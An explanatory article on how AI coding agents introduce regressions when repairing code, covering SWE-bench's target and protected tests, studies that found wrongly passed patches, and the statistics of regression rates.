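# Regressions in code repair by AI agents: why agents break working behaviour and how the damage is measured

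## What a regression is when an agent repairs code

A regression is a fault that a change to a program introduces into something that worked before. The change may be a bug fix, a new feature or a clean-up of old code. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as software that has returned to a "less developed state". AI coding agents, which are language models that take a report of a fault, search through a project, edit its files and return a repair, can also cause regressions. An agent can fix the reported fault and break something else in the process.

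A project keeps its source code in a repository, a directory of files together with the history of their changes. Most repositories also contain a test suite, a set of short programs that call the project's code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Users report faults by writing notes called issues. A developer who wants to fix one prepares a patch, which lists the lines to remove from and add to each file, and usually submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can review and merge.

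### A repair run from issue to patch

A coding agent works in repeated steps and needs a harness to do so, which is the software that gives the model tools, passes back their results and ends the run. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early harness and documented it in *SWE-agent* in enough detail for readers to follow a run from start to finish.

The harness first gives the model its instructions, the text of the issue and a working copy of the repository. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output for the model to read before the next step. A search command finds files or strings and lists up to 50 matches; if there are more, the harness prompts the model to narrow the query. A viewer shows up to 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command replaces a range of lines. In one example from Yang and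 colleagues, the model has opened a 3,093-line file. It writes that the code needs to check that all powers are the same, then replaces lines 404 to 407, and the viewer shows the new version. If an edit contains a syntax error, the harness discards it and prompts the model to try again, but a syntax check cannot catch code that runs and does the wrong thing.

The model can also run ordinary shell commands, including the project's own tests. When it submits, the final state of the files determines the patch. Yang and colleagues set a budget of $4 per task, and if a run went over it, the harness submitted whatever edits existed at that moment.

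Other harnesses give the model more or less freedom. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent provides only a general command line, RepairAgent restricts which tools the model may use at each stage, and Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair.

### The two duties of a repair

The patch has to change the behaviour described in the issue and leave the rest of the program working. Two groups of tests check these requirements, and a test's group depends on its results before and after the reference patch, which the project's developers wrote. Target tests, or fail-to-pass tests, fail before the reference patch and pass after it. Protected tests, or pass-to-pass tests, pass both before and after.

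A small invented example shows how an agent can meet the first duty and fail the second. A project has a function that reads dates, and another function, in a different file, that prints a label for an invoice:

```python
# dates.py
def parse_date(text):
    if not text:
        return None
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d").date()

# invoices.py
def due_label(record):
    due = parse_date(record["due"])
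    return "no due date" if due is None else due.isoformat()
```

An issue complains that `parse_date` silently accepts empty input and asks for an error instead. The agent finds the function and changes one line:

```python
    if not text:
        raise ValueError("empty date")
```

Two tests then bear on the patch:

```python
def test_empty_input_raises():        # target test
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
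        parse_date("")

def test_label_without_due_date():    # protected test
    assert due_label({"due": ""}) == "no due date"
```

The first test fails before the patch and passes after it, while the second passes before and fails after. The agent has done what the issue asked, but `due_label`, which it did not change, now crashes on every invoice without a due date because it relied on `None` as a signal. A developer who knew the project would have changed both files, for instance by making `due_label` check for an empty field before calling the parser. With that change as the reference patch, the second test passes both before and after, so it counts as protected.

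Ho and colleagues, following an older classification, would call this a remote regression, because the failure appears in code that the patch didn't change. They give a real case from a Java library for running commands on other machines. A developer made one method escape the percent sign, but a second, unchanged method still relied on its callers to escape it, so the program escaped it twice. In a local regression, the edited code itself stops working. For example, a one-line change to an XML parser lowercased the names of closing tags but not opening tags, so tags with capitals no longer matched. In a third type, the change exposes an old bug that earlier code had hidden. The distinction matters for an agent because it may be able to find a local regression just by rereading its edit, but to find a remote one it has to read or run code not mentioned in the issue.

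### One verdict for both duties

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of agents on this kind of work. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, each based on a real issue and the pull request that resolved it. The repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests, while the reference patches edit an average of 1.7 files and 33 lines. *SWE-bench* has had many successors, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues with images and for new features.

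Grading starts from a fresh copy of the repository. The grading software adds the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the model has not seen, then applies the model's patch and runs the tests. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies a Docker container for this, an isolated software environment that keeps results the same from one computer to the next. The rule for success is strict:

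resolved = the patch applies, **and** every target test passes, **and** every protected test passes.

A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. The median task has one target test and 51 protected tests, so most of the tests a repair can fail are protected ones. For example, one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn has one target test and nine protected tests. The reported bug is that a regression model (in the statistical sense) crashes when its input consists of true/false values. The target test feeds the model such values, and the protected tests check that it still handles sparse data, sample weights and other things it could handle before.

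OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the protected tests as a check on "existing unrelated functionality". This functionality is unrelated only to the issue. In the date example, the invoice label has nothing to do with the complaint, but it depends directly on the line the agent edited.

The SWE-bench rule is a sensible definition of a finished repair, since a maintainer would not want a fix that breaks the invoices. But it is poorly suited to studying regressions, because patches that fail in different ways all receive the same mark. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that partial fixes, patches that cause regressions and runs that produce no valid patch all count as unsuccessful. In an appendix, however, Jimenez and colleagues sorted every patch that applied cleanly into six outcomes. The counts below are for Claude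 2, a model from 2023.

| Target tests | Protected tests | Name of the outcome | Patches by Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pass | all pass | Resolved | 110 |
| all pass | at least one fails | Breaking Resolved | 26 |
| some pass | all pass | Partially Resolved | 15 |
| some pass | at least one fails | Work in Progress | 20 |
| none pass | all pass | No-Op | 471 |
| none pass | at least one fails | Regression | 436 |

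The date-parser patch belongs in the second row. The appendix uses "Regression" only for patches that break something and fix nothing, which is narrower than the usual meaning. In the usual sense, the second, fourth and sixth rows all contain regressions, 482 patches in total. The other 486 unresolved patches broke no protected test and mostly left the software unchanged, but the single verdict groups them with the patches that made it worse. Claude 2 wrote each patch in one pass and could not run any code, so these numbers are no guide to the regression rates of current agents, although the six categories apply to any agent.

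Published results still often leave this information out. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a dataset page from a Stanford laboratory, lists 67,000 individual results, each a 1 or a 0, for 134 systems on the 500 tasks of a later subset of the benchmark. The table shows that a system failed a task, but not whether it left the bug in place or fixed the bug and broke a neighbouring function. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) complain in *TDAD* that leaderboards also omit the results of the protected tests, even though the grading software runs those tests every time. People also use the vocabulary loosely. The "resolution rate" in *TDAD*, for example, counts only target tests, so it can include a patch that SWE-bench would reject for a regression.

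### Faults that resemble regressions

The most common related failure is an incomplete fix. Suppose the issue had asked `parse_date` to raise an error for an empty string or a missing value, and the agent had added the error only for the missing value. The target test with the empty string would still fail, but this would not be a regression because the patch broke nothing that worked before, including the invoice label.

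*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) uses sets of inputs to distinguish an incomplete fix from a regression. An input here may be a whole series of calls. The inputs a program handles wrongly form the set I_bug, and those it handles correctly form I_correct. A patch repairs a set R of inputs within I_bug and breaks a set B within I_correct. A perfect patch has R = I_bug and B = ∅. The fix is incomplete if R is only part of I_bug, and the patch has introduced a regression if B contains any inputs. These conditions are independent, and one patch can meet both.

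A second difficulty is that tests sample only a few points from these sets. If the project had no test for invoices without a due date, the agent's patch would still break them, but every test would pass and SWE-bench would count the issue as resolved. This is a regression in the broad sense, because something that worked no longer does, yet it will not appear in any rate that researchers compute from test results. Researchers also cannot count every untested change in behaviour as damage, because every repair changes some behaviour on purpose. Where no test records what the project's developers want, somebody has to judge whether a change was part of the request.

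Engineers also use "regression" for a decline in the agent itself, such as when a company replaces the agent's model and the new version solves fewer of the same tasks. A change of harness can also cause such a decline, because results depend heavily on the harness. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of a set of 300 tasks with Yang and colleagues' harness and 11% with a plain command line. This kind of regression is measured separately from regressions in the code, because a new version may solve more tasks than its predecessor and still break more protected tests.

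### Regression testing and early automatic repair

Regression testing is much older than coding agents. After a change, developers rerun tests that passed earlier and look for new failures. In a large project, a full run takes too long to repeat after every edit, so researchers developed regression test selection, which picks the tests that a change could affect. Alonso and colleagues trace this work through tools that follow dependencies between classes, files or individual methods.

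Automatic repair also predates language models, and its early tools had a serious problem with regressions. They took a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test failed, and searched for any edit that made all the tests pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues examined two of these tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, which both delete pieces of code or copy them from elsewhere in the same program. They ran the tools on 778 faulty student programs from a beginners' C course, written for exercises such as finding the median of three numbers. They gave the tools the instructor's tests and kept back a second, independently produced suite to grade the patches. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the second suite.

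Some of the tests in the missing 25% may have failed before the repair as well, so that figure is not a regression rate. Comparing each program before and after repair gives better evidence. When a program passed most of its tests to begin with, both tools were more likely to lower its score on the second suite than to raise it. These were tiny programs by novices, but *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, later examined the same question in real-world Java software. Other studies of the early tools found much the same weakness. Researchers call a patch "overfitting" when it passes the given tests without being a correct general solution. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites estimates that 73% to 81% of patches overfit in one study and 92% to 98% in another, depending on the tool and the programs. Yu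 and colleagues report from earlier work that most patches by GenProg and two similar tools avoided the bug by deleting functionality.

Yu and colleagues then gave a repair tool extra tests, which another program generated by recording what the faulty software currently did. This reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where they occurred, but did little for incomplete fixes. If the program already handles an input correctly, a test recorded from it will catch any patch that changes the output. But the output recorded for an input that triggers the bug is wrong, so only someone who knows what the program should do can write a correct test for it.

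## How protected tests are chosen and what they miss

Benchmarks for coding agents take their tests from the project's own developers, who know what the program should do and usually write or change a few tests when they fix a bug. Benchmark builders then have to sort these tests into target tests and protected tests.

### Two runs and four lists

Jimenez and colleagues describe the procedure for SWE-bench in an appendix. They split a merged pull request by file path. Edits to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path form the test patch, and the rest form the reference patch. They restore the repository to its state just before the pull request, install it, apply the test patch alone and run the tests. Then they add the reference patch and run the same tests again.

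Every test now has two results, which place it in one of four lists. The date parser, whose developers wanted an error for empty input, could produce all four:

| Without the fix | With the fix | List | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | fail-to-pass (target) | empty input raises an error |
| passes | passes | pass-to-pass (protected) | "2024-03-01" gives 1 March 2024 |
| fails | fails | fail-to-fail | a two-digit year, which the parser has never supported |
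| passes | fails | pass-to-fail | a leftover test still expects `None` for empty input |

SWE-bench uses only the target and protected tests for grading. A fail-to-fail test gives no information about the repair, and grading with a pass-to-fail test would penalise an agent for doing what the developers did.

The test patch is applied before the first run, so if the developers rewrote an old test, only the new version runs. If they had changed the leftover test to expect an error, it would fail in the first run, pass in the second and become a target test.

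Jimenez and colleagues discard a candidate task if it has no target test or if the first run produces errors about missing names. Such errors probably mean that the tests call a function whose name the developers made up for their fix, which no agent could guess. Of 11,407 candidates, 2,294 survived this stage.

The two lists are then stored with the task and do not change, and the grading software compares the agent's results with them. If the agent's patch does not apply, the software tries to repair its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, it scores zero.

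Grading needs a clean environment because an agent may install packages or leave temporary files during its run, and a test could then pass only on the agent's machine. Jimenez and colleagues originally prepared one Python environment for each release of a project, and SWE-bench later moved to containers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) keep the agent and the grader in separate containers and give the grader only the version history the agent has committed.

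Careful builders also remove flaky tests, whose results can change between runs on the same code, before finalizing the lists. Jimenez and colleagues describe only one test run before the reference patch and one after, so a flaky test could land in any of the four lists by chance. Some later builders checked for this. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for their SWE-Maintain benchmark repeatedly and discarded tasks with inconsistent results.

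### Tests outside the edited files

SWE-bench runs every test in the test files that the developers edited in their pull request, rather than the project's whole test suite. The protected tests are therefore the older tests that happen to share a file with a new or changed one. Their average number per task ranges from about 33 in the web framework Flask to 242 in the plotting library Matplotlib.

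This can hide the kind of damage in the date example. Suppose the developers put their new test in `test_dates.py`, while the test for invoices without a due date is in `test_invoices.py`, which they had no reason to change. The invoice test passes before and after the reference patch, so it meets the definition of a protected test, but SWE-bench would not run it. The agent's patch would cause a crash on those invoices and still count as resolved. Remote regressions are probably more likely than local ones to be missed this way, because projects tend to keep the tests for a piece of code together.

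Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. All had passed the official grading. The researchers ran every test file in the repository on each patch, looking for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the tool's patch. To exclude flaky tests, they ran each such test 20 more times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for spaces at the ends of lines.

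| Tool | Patches graded as correct | Patches that failed the full suite | Resolved before | Resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of the failures was in Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for session data to use an older encoding under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the edited files, but a test in another file showed that the old decoding function could not read what the new code had written.

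Wang and colleagues say that all 68 of these patches introduced regressions. This is likely true of most of them, but the comparison does not quite establish it. They compared each patch with the developers' fix rather than with the code before the fix, so a test that had been failing all along, and that only the developers' fix repaired, would also count. The 7.8% figure also covers only patches that had passed SWE-bench. It leaves out those that failed, including any that broke a protected test, so it measures what the official tests missed rather than the rate of regressions among all patches.

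### Behaviour without a test

Running the full suite is an easy remedy, but it cannot reveal damage to behaviour that no test covers. Wang and colleagues looked for such damage with PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write a test that gives different results for the agent's patch and the reference patch.

PatchDiff first runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that either patch changed. It then selects up to ten of these that the developers' tests call directly, since developers usually have firm expectations of them. For each function, it prompts GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The prompt includes both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a current test reaches the changed lines. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch and keeps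 it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The full test suite had exposed fewer than a fifth of these 260. In a comparison on 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found a difference for 56, while the general-purpose test generators Pynguin and CoverUp found none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary regression test generation, however, because Pynguin mostly crashed and CoverUp often failed to set up a project's environment.

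A difference from the reference patch may be harmless, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. Of the wrong patches, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, 6 were incomplete fixes, 3 made an unnecessary change and 2 contained plain coding errors. Unnecessary changes can also do damage, as when one patch for Django fixed the bug but repeated a line of code, which put duplicate entries in a list.

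CodeStory's patch for the algebra library SymPy passed the official tests despite introducing a regression. Before the patch, when automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy rejected an ordinary point in the plane, wrongly reporting that it had imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error, but SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary, which it had correctly rejected before. The official tests did not cover imaginary coordinates with evaluation off.

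Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the patches graded as correct were wrong. This figure assumes that the other suspicious patches resembled the sample, and it includes the patches that only the full suite had caught. They estimate that the wrong patches inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract). These estimates count incomplete fixes as well as regressions.

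They could not reach a verdict on the remaining 51 patches, two-thirds of the sample. In one case, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file caused an error because its canvas attribute could not be saved. The tool's patch took a common approach and left the canvas empty when the figure was loaded again, while the developers' patch kept it available. The issue does not specify what should happen to the canvas, so there is no basis in the repository for deciding whether its absence counts as damage.

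*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach on a larger set of agents but started from the issue rather than the changed functions. Its generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository. The model chooses files, then functions, then lines where a new test would fit, and writes the test. If the reference patch and an agent's patch give different results on it, two of the researchers inspect the case. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite (a subset of 300 tasks). Of the patches marked as passing, 92 of 584 were wrong for the 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 170 of 599 were wrong for the 23 in SWE-bench Lite.

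These high shares come from tasks with known gaps in their tests and do not apply to the benchmark as a whole. They are also weaker evidence about regressions than the PatchDiff results, because tests written from an issue mainly check the requested behaviour. In the paper's main example, the plotting library Seaborn needed to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The developers' test removed values from both the x and y columns in the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only x had a missing value. The patch was an incomplete fix, and the error would count as a regression only if Seaborn had previously handled such data correctly.

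The same study also found errors in the short program that SWE-bench uses to read test names and results from the printed log. The program misread some logs that spread one test over several lines. For one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a test's description, as the name of a protected test. For another task, 55 entries in the protected list were wrong. Correcting these errors changed the stored lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and revealed 79 patches there that should have failed. Together, the new tests and these corrections overturned 345 passing verdicts, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite.

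### Failures that are not regressions

Errors in the other direction make agents look more destructive than they are. A flaky protected test can fail during grading by chance, and the grader will record a regression. If a task has n protected tests, and each fails by chance with probability p independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each protected test fails at random in one run out of a thousand, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is about 5% with 51 tests, the median, and about 22% with 242, Matplotlib's average. Real flaky tests are neither equally unreliable nor independent, but the formula shows why each test must be more stable when the protected list is longer, if researchers want to count the patches that break anything at all.

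Repeated runs mainly catch tests that fail often. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row, so the filter that Wang and colleagues used would usually catch it. A test that fails in 1% of runs would pass the filter 82% of the time.

Tests can also be stricter than the request. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to find SWE-bench tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. The tasks they approved became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed to solve. It reported that at least 59.4% still had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Another OpenAI audit that year found flaws in about 30% of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark.

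Neither percentage is an error rate for regressions, because the 138 tasks were a selection of difficult cases and many kinds of excessive strictness affect only target tests. For example, a test may require a particular wording for a new error message that the issue never mentions. That test cannot pass until the developers add the message, so it must be a target test. The same is true of a test for a second change in the same pull request. Such flaws make correct repairs look like failures but do not add to the regression count.

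A protected test can also be too strict because it checks an incidental detail of the old behaviour, such as the order of items in a list that users treat as unordered. If the reference patch preserves the order, the test stays on the protected list, and an equally good patch that changes the order will appear to have caused a regression. To correct regression rates, auditors would need to look for such tests in the protected lists.

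Some tests have to fail after a correct change. If the task is to raise an error on empty input and an old test expects `None`, any agent or human developer who does the task correctly will break that test. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) studies how well agents deal with such cases, using 314 changes from 10 Java projects. It distinguishes breaking tests, which fail after the change, from stale tests, which still pass but no longer meaningfully check the updated behaviour, and missing tests, which need to be written. Only a breaking test can produce a false regression. A stale test can lead to missed regressions, because it stays on the protected list but can no longer reveal much damage.

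For a single task, SWE-bench avoids most false alarms from obsolete tests in two ways. It replaces the test files that the developers edited with their updated versions, and it ignores tests that passed before the developers' fix but fail after it. The second step excludes tests that the fix made obsolete but the developers had not yet updated. According to *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and updating tests, developers may update a test in a later revision than the code. Both steps depend on the developers' solution, so if an agent chooses another valid design that makes a different test obsolete, the grader will count a regression.

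Outside a benchmark, there is no reference patch to identify the obsolete tests. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* reports that even an exhaustive analysis of which tests depend on the changed code found only 66% of the affected tests. The agents did especially badly at identifying stale tests, and relied almost entirely on seeing a test fail. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of stale tests they found with the share of their choices that were right, was about 36%. When a protected test fails in ordinary development, somebody therefore has to decide whether to repair the code or change the test.

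### Checking a chain of requests

Obsolete tests cause more trouble when an agent handles a chain, a sequence of requests that each start from the code left by the previous one. Suppose the first request asks for `parse_date` to raise an error on empty input, and the third asks for it to return a special "missing" value instead. The test from the first request should still pass after the second request but must fail after the third. A grader that still ran it after the third request would penalize the agent for following instructions.

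Pan and colleagues deal with this through cumulative replay. SWE-Maintain contains 100 chains of three requests each, from 50 Python projects. Before any agent attempts a chain, they apply the developers' patches in order and, after each patch, run the tests from all the requests so far. Each request must first pass the usual check of its target and protected tests on its own. This check compares the code just before the developers' patch for that request, with any earlier patches in the chain already applied, to the code just after it.

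This check does not rule out a conflict between requests. Let Tᵢ be the tests for request i, leaving out any that a later request has deliberately superseded. The chain as a whole must then satisfy:

- S₁ passes T₁;
- S₂ passes T₁ and T₂;
- S₃ passes T₁, T₂ and T₃.

When a later developer patch intentionally changes behaviour that an earlier test checks, Pan and colleagues stop counting the test from that point. In the date example, the test for the error would count after the first and second requests but not after the third. If a patch conflicts with an earlier test for any other reason, they reject the chain.

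Replay is also necessary because these chains skip parts of the real history. For 139 of the 200 requests that come second or third in a chain, Pan and colleagues left out commits between the selected changes, sometimes more than 300. The developers' patches are therefore applied to versions of the code that never existed in the project, and running the tests is the only way to confirm that they still work there.

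Cuadron and Gupta apply the same principle to much longer chains. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 Python projects. They freeze the versions of all outside libraries in an offline container and release a chain only if the developers' patches pass every hidden test at every state in that container.

Replay supports a fairly strong claim that the agent's code is to blame for a failure. If a test from the first request fails after an agent has finished the third, the developers' patches show that the tests don't contradict one another, because those patches passed all of them at the same point. If the environment is also the same, a missing package or a newer library version can't be the cause. The failure must come from code that the agent wrote, or failed to write, somewhere in the chain.

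A failing test for an earlier request is not necessarily a regression. For example, if the agent never made `parse_date` raise an error as requested, the test for that behaviour fails after every request, although nothing has broken. Cuadron and Gupta therefore run the tests for all requests so far after each submission, and count a regression only where a test passed before the submission and fails after it. This shows which request the agent was working on when the damage occurred, and avoids counting one early mistake as a new regression at every later step.

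Replay also doesn't solve the problem of overly strict tests. It proves that one series of patches can pass all the tests, but another valid series might not. For instance, if an agent gives a function a different name, it could fail a later test that calls the function by the developers' name. Pan and colleagues try to prevent this by tracing each hidden test to a requirement in the request and checking that later requests do not depend on how the developers implemented earlier ones. Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt every request, starting from the developers' code and without seeing the tests. Between them, the models solved 78% of the requests in the final benchmark. The researchers checked the rest for behaviour that the tests required but the request didn't mention, and either rewrote the request or kept it as difficult but fair.

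## Regression rates for a single patch

A grader runs the protected tests on an agent's patch and records how many it ran and how many failed. Researchers combine these counts over many patches in several ways, and the same patches can look nearly harmless or very destructive depending on the formula.

Suppose an agent submits N patches. Patch i has nᵢ protected tests, and bᵢ of them fail after the patch. Four measures are then:

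- test-level regression rate = (b₁ + … + b_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N)
- patch-level regression rate = (number of patches with bᵢ > 0) / N
- mean of per-patch fractions = (b₁/n₁ + … + b_N/n_N) / N
- count of total failures = number of patches with bᵢ = nᵢ

Alonso and colleagues report all of these except the mean of fractions in *TDAD*.

An invented example with five patches shows how much the measures can differ. Four patches have 10 protected tests each and the fifth has 360, for a total of 400. The table compares two ways the agent could do damage.

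| Measure | Two small patches break one test each | The large patch breaks all its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test-level rate | 2/400 = 0.5% | 360/400 = 90% |
| Patch-level rate | 2/5 = 40% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Mean of per-patch fractions | (1/10 + 1/10)/5 = 4% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Count of total failures | 0 | 1 |

A maintainer who wants to know how often a patch will break something needs the patch-level rate. This rate doesn't measure severity, so a patch that breaks one test counts as much as one that breaks 360.

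The test-level rate is the number of protected tests the agent broke divided by the number run, across all patches. It reflects severity but gives more weight to patches with more tests. In the example, the large patch carries 90% of the weight. A patch's weight also depends partly on developers' habits, since one developer may put 20 checks into a single test and another may write 20 separate tests for the same behaviour.

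The mean of per-patch fractions gives every patch equal weight and estimates how much of its tested behaviour an average patch breaks. It is coarse for patches with few protected tests, since a patch with only one can only score 0% or 100%. Dividing this mean by the patch-level rate gives the average fraction of tests broken among patches that broke at least one. That average is 10% if the two small patches break one test each, and 100% if the large patch breaks all of its tests.

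The count of total failures identifies patches that may have stopped the program from loading, which a single bad import can do. These patches dominate a test-level rate, but they are probably less dangerous than a patch that breaks one test in 360, because anyone who runs the program will notice the failure.

### Combining repairs and damage in one score

Some comparisons need a single number that rewards repairs and penalizes damage:

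net score = resolution rate − λ × regression rate.

The weight λ expresses how bad a regression is compared with an unresolved issue. If one agent resolves 60% of its issues with a patch-level regression rate of 20%, and a more careful agent resolves 55% with a rate of 10%, the careful agent scores higher when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.5, avoiding two damaging patches is worth giving up one repair, so the two agents score the same.

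No value of λ is correct for every project, and the choice of regression rate also affects the score. Suppose all five patches in the example pass their target tests and λ is 1. With the patch-level rate, the agent scores 60% if it breaks one test in each of two small patches and 80% if it breaks most of the tests in the large one. With the test-level rate, the scores are 99.5% and 10%, which reverses the order.

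The resolution rate in this formula should count only target tests. Under SWE-bench's stricter rule, a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else would get no credit for the repair and would also incur the penalty.

### Choices that move a rate

An empty patch cannot break a test, so counting empty patches makes an agent that often gives up look safe. Alonso and colleagues leave them out, so their rate describes only the tasks on which the agent submitted a patch. Their unaided agent submitted 86 patches for 100 tasks, and 26 of those patches broke protected tests. Its patch-level rate is therefore 30.2%, but it would be 26% over all the tasks. Leaving out empty patches also means that two agents may be compared on different tasks, because each gives up on different ones. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the agents only on tasks for which both submitted a patch.

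Counting only patches that repair the issue can have a larger effect on the rate. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2 into six outcomes, and 482 of them (45%) broke at least one protected test. Those 482 patches are 21% of all 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Of the 136 patches that passed every target test, 26 (19%) broke a protected one. This last rate is the most relevant to developers who check that a patch fixes the reported fault before they consider merging it. Because Claude 2 is an old model, only the differences between the three rates are of interest. Among issues that SWE-bench marks as resolved, the rate would be zero, because a patch must pass every protected test to resolve an issue.

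Agents also give different answers from run to run. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks set in interactive sessions with a user, ran each model twice per task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks in an average run but only 52% in both runs, so about 22% of the tasks had one success and one failure. For GLM-5.1, with 52% and 35%, the share was about 34%. These figures are for success, and regressions may vary more or less, but they suggest that a patch-level regression rate from one run per task should allow for chance.

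Researchers who run an agent several times on each task have to say how they combined the results. If an agent has a 10% chance of causing a regression on each task, its average regression rate over five runs will be near 10%. The share of tasks on which at least one run causes a regression will be near 41%, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The average is the better guide for a developer who asks for one patch and uses it.

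### Why thousands of tests may be a small sample

A test-level rate often comes from thousands of test results, but these results are not independent, because tests of the same patch tend to fail together. For example, an edit that stops a module from loading makes every test that imports it fail. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independence, so it makes the rate look more precise than it is.

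Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect. If each patch has m tests and the results within a patch have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 tests per patch and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 50, so 10,000 test results would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. Unequal numbers of tests per patch reduce the information further.

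In *TDAD*, the unaided agent broke 562 of 9,245 protected tests, or 6.08%. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 5.6% to 6.6%. But two patches, both for the astronomy library Astropy, account for 402 of the 562 failures. Without those two patches, the rate would be 1.8%, far outside the interval.

A cluster bootstrap gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws N patches at random with replacement from the original N, keeping each patch's tests together, and computes the rate for the new set. Some patches may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the five-patch example where the large patch breaks everything, about a third of the draws would miss that patch and give a rate of 0%. The rest would give 90% or more, so the rate from these five patches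 is too unstable to be a useful estimate.

Patches for the same project may also resemble one another, because they share fragile code and a style of testing. To allow for this, the researcher draws whole repositories instead of single patches when calculating the interval. SWE-bench has only 12 repositories, so the interval will be wide, and it will still provide little information about projects unlike those 12.

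*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives resolution rates as the mean of five runs, with a 95% interval calculated from all the individual attempts. If such a calculation treats five attempts at one task as five independent observations, the interval will be too narrow. More runs give a more precise estimate of how an agent does on the chosen tasks, but reducing the uncertainty about how it would do elsewhere requires more tasks and more projects.

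### Four agents on bugs in several places

A repair that needs several coordinated edits gives an agent more opportunities to break something. For instance, if a developer changes a method's parameters, every call to that method has to change too. Nashid, Ding and colleagues studied such repairs in *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2025). They collected 404 bugs from Java and Python projects, where fixing each bug required changes to at least two separate blocks of code, known as hunks.

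The researchers gave every bug to four agents, for a total of 1,616 runs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-cli and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted a bug as repaired if no available test failed afterwards, so a repair that counted had no regression those tests could detect. Claude Code repaired 92.82% of the bugs and Qwen Code repaired 26.98%.

Those figures set an upper limit on the patch-level regression rate. A patch that breaks a test cannot count as a repair, so Claude Code can have broken tests on at most 7.2% of the bugs (29 of 404). The limit for Qwen Code is 73%, which is too high to be informative because many of its failures may have left the program unchanged.

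To measure the damage more directly, Nashid and colleagues define "regression reduction" as

RR = failing tests before the patch − failing tests after the patch.

The name RR is misleading, because in a successful run RR mostly measures the repair. If a patch fixes f failing tests and breaks b passing ones, then RR = f − b. A patch that fixes five tests and breaks three has an RR of 2, the same as a patch that fixes two and breaks none. An RR of zero may mean that the patch changed no test result or that it fixed as many tests as it broke.

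A negative value means that more tests fail after the patch than before, so the agent must have broken something. An RR of −4, for example, implies at least four regressions, and more if the patch also fixed some tests. A developer who accepted that patch would have to fix the new faults and whatever remained of the old one.

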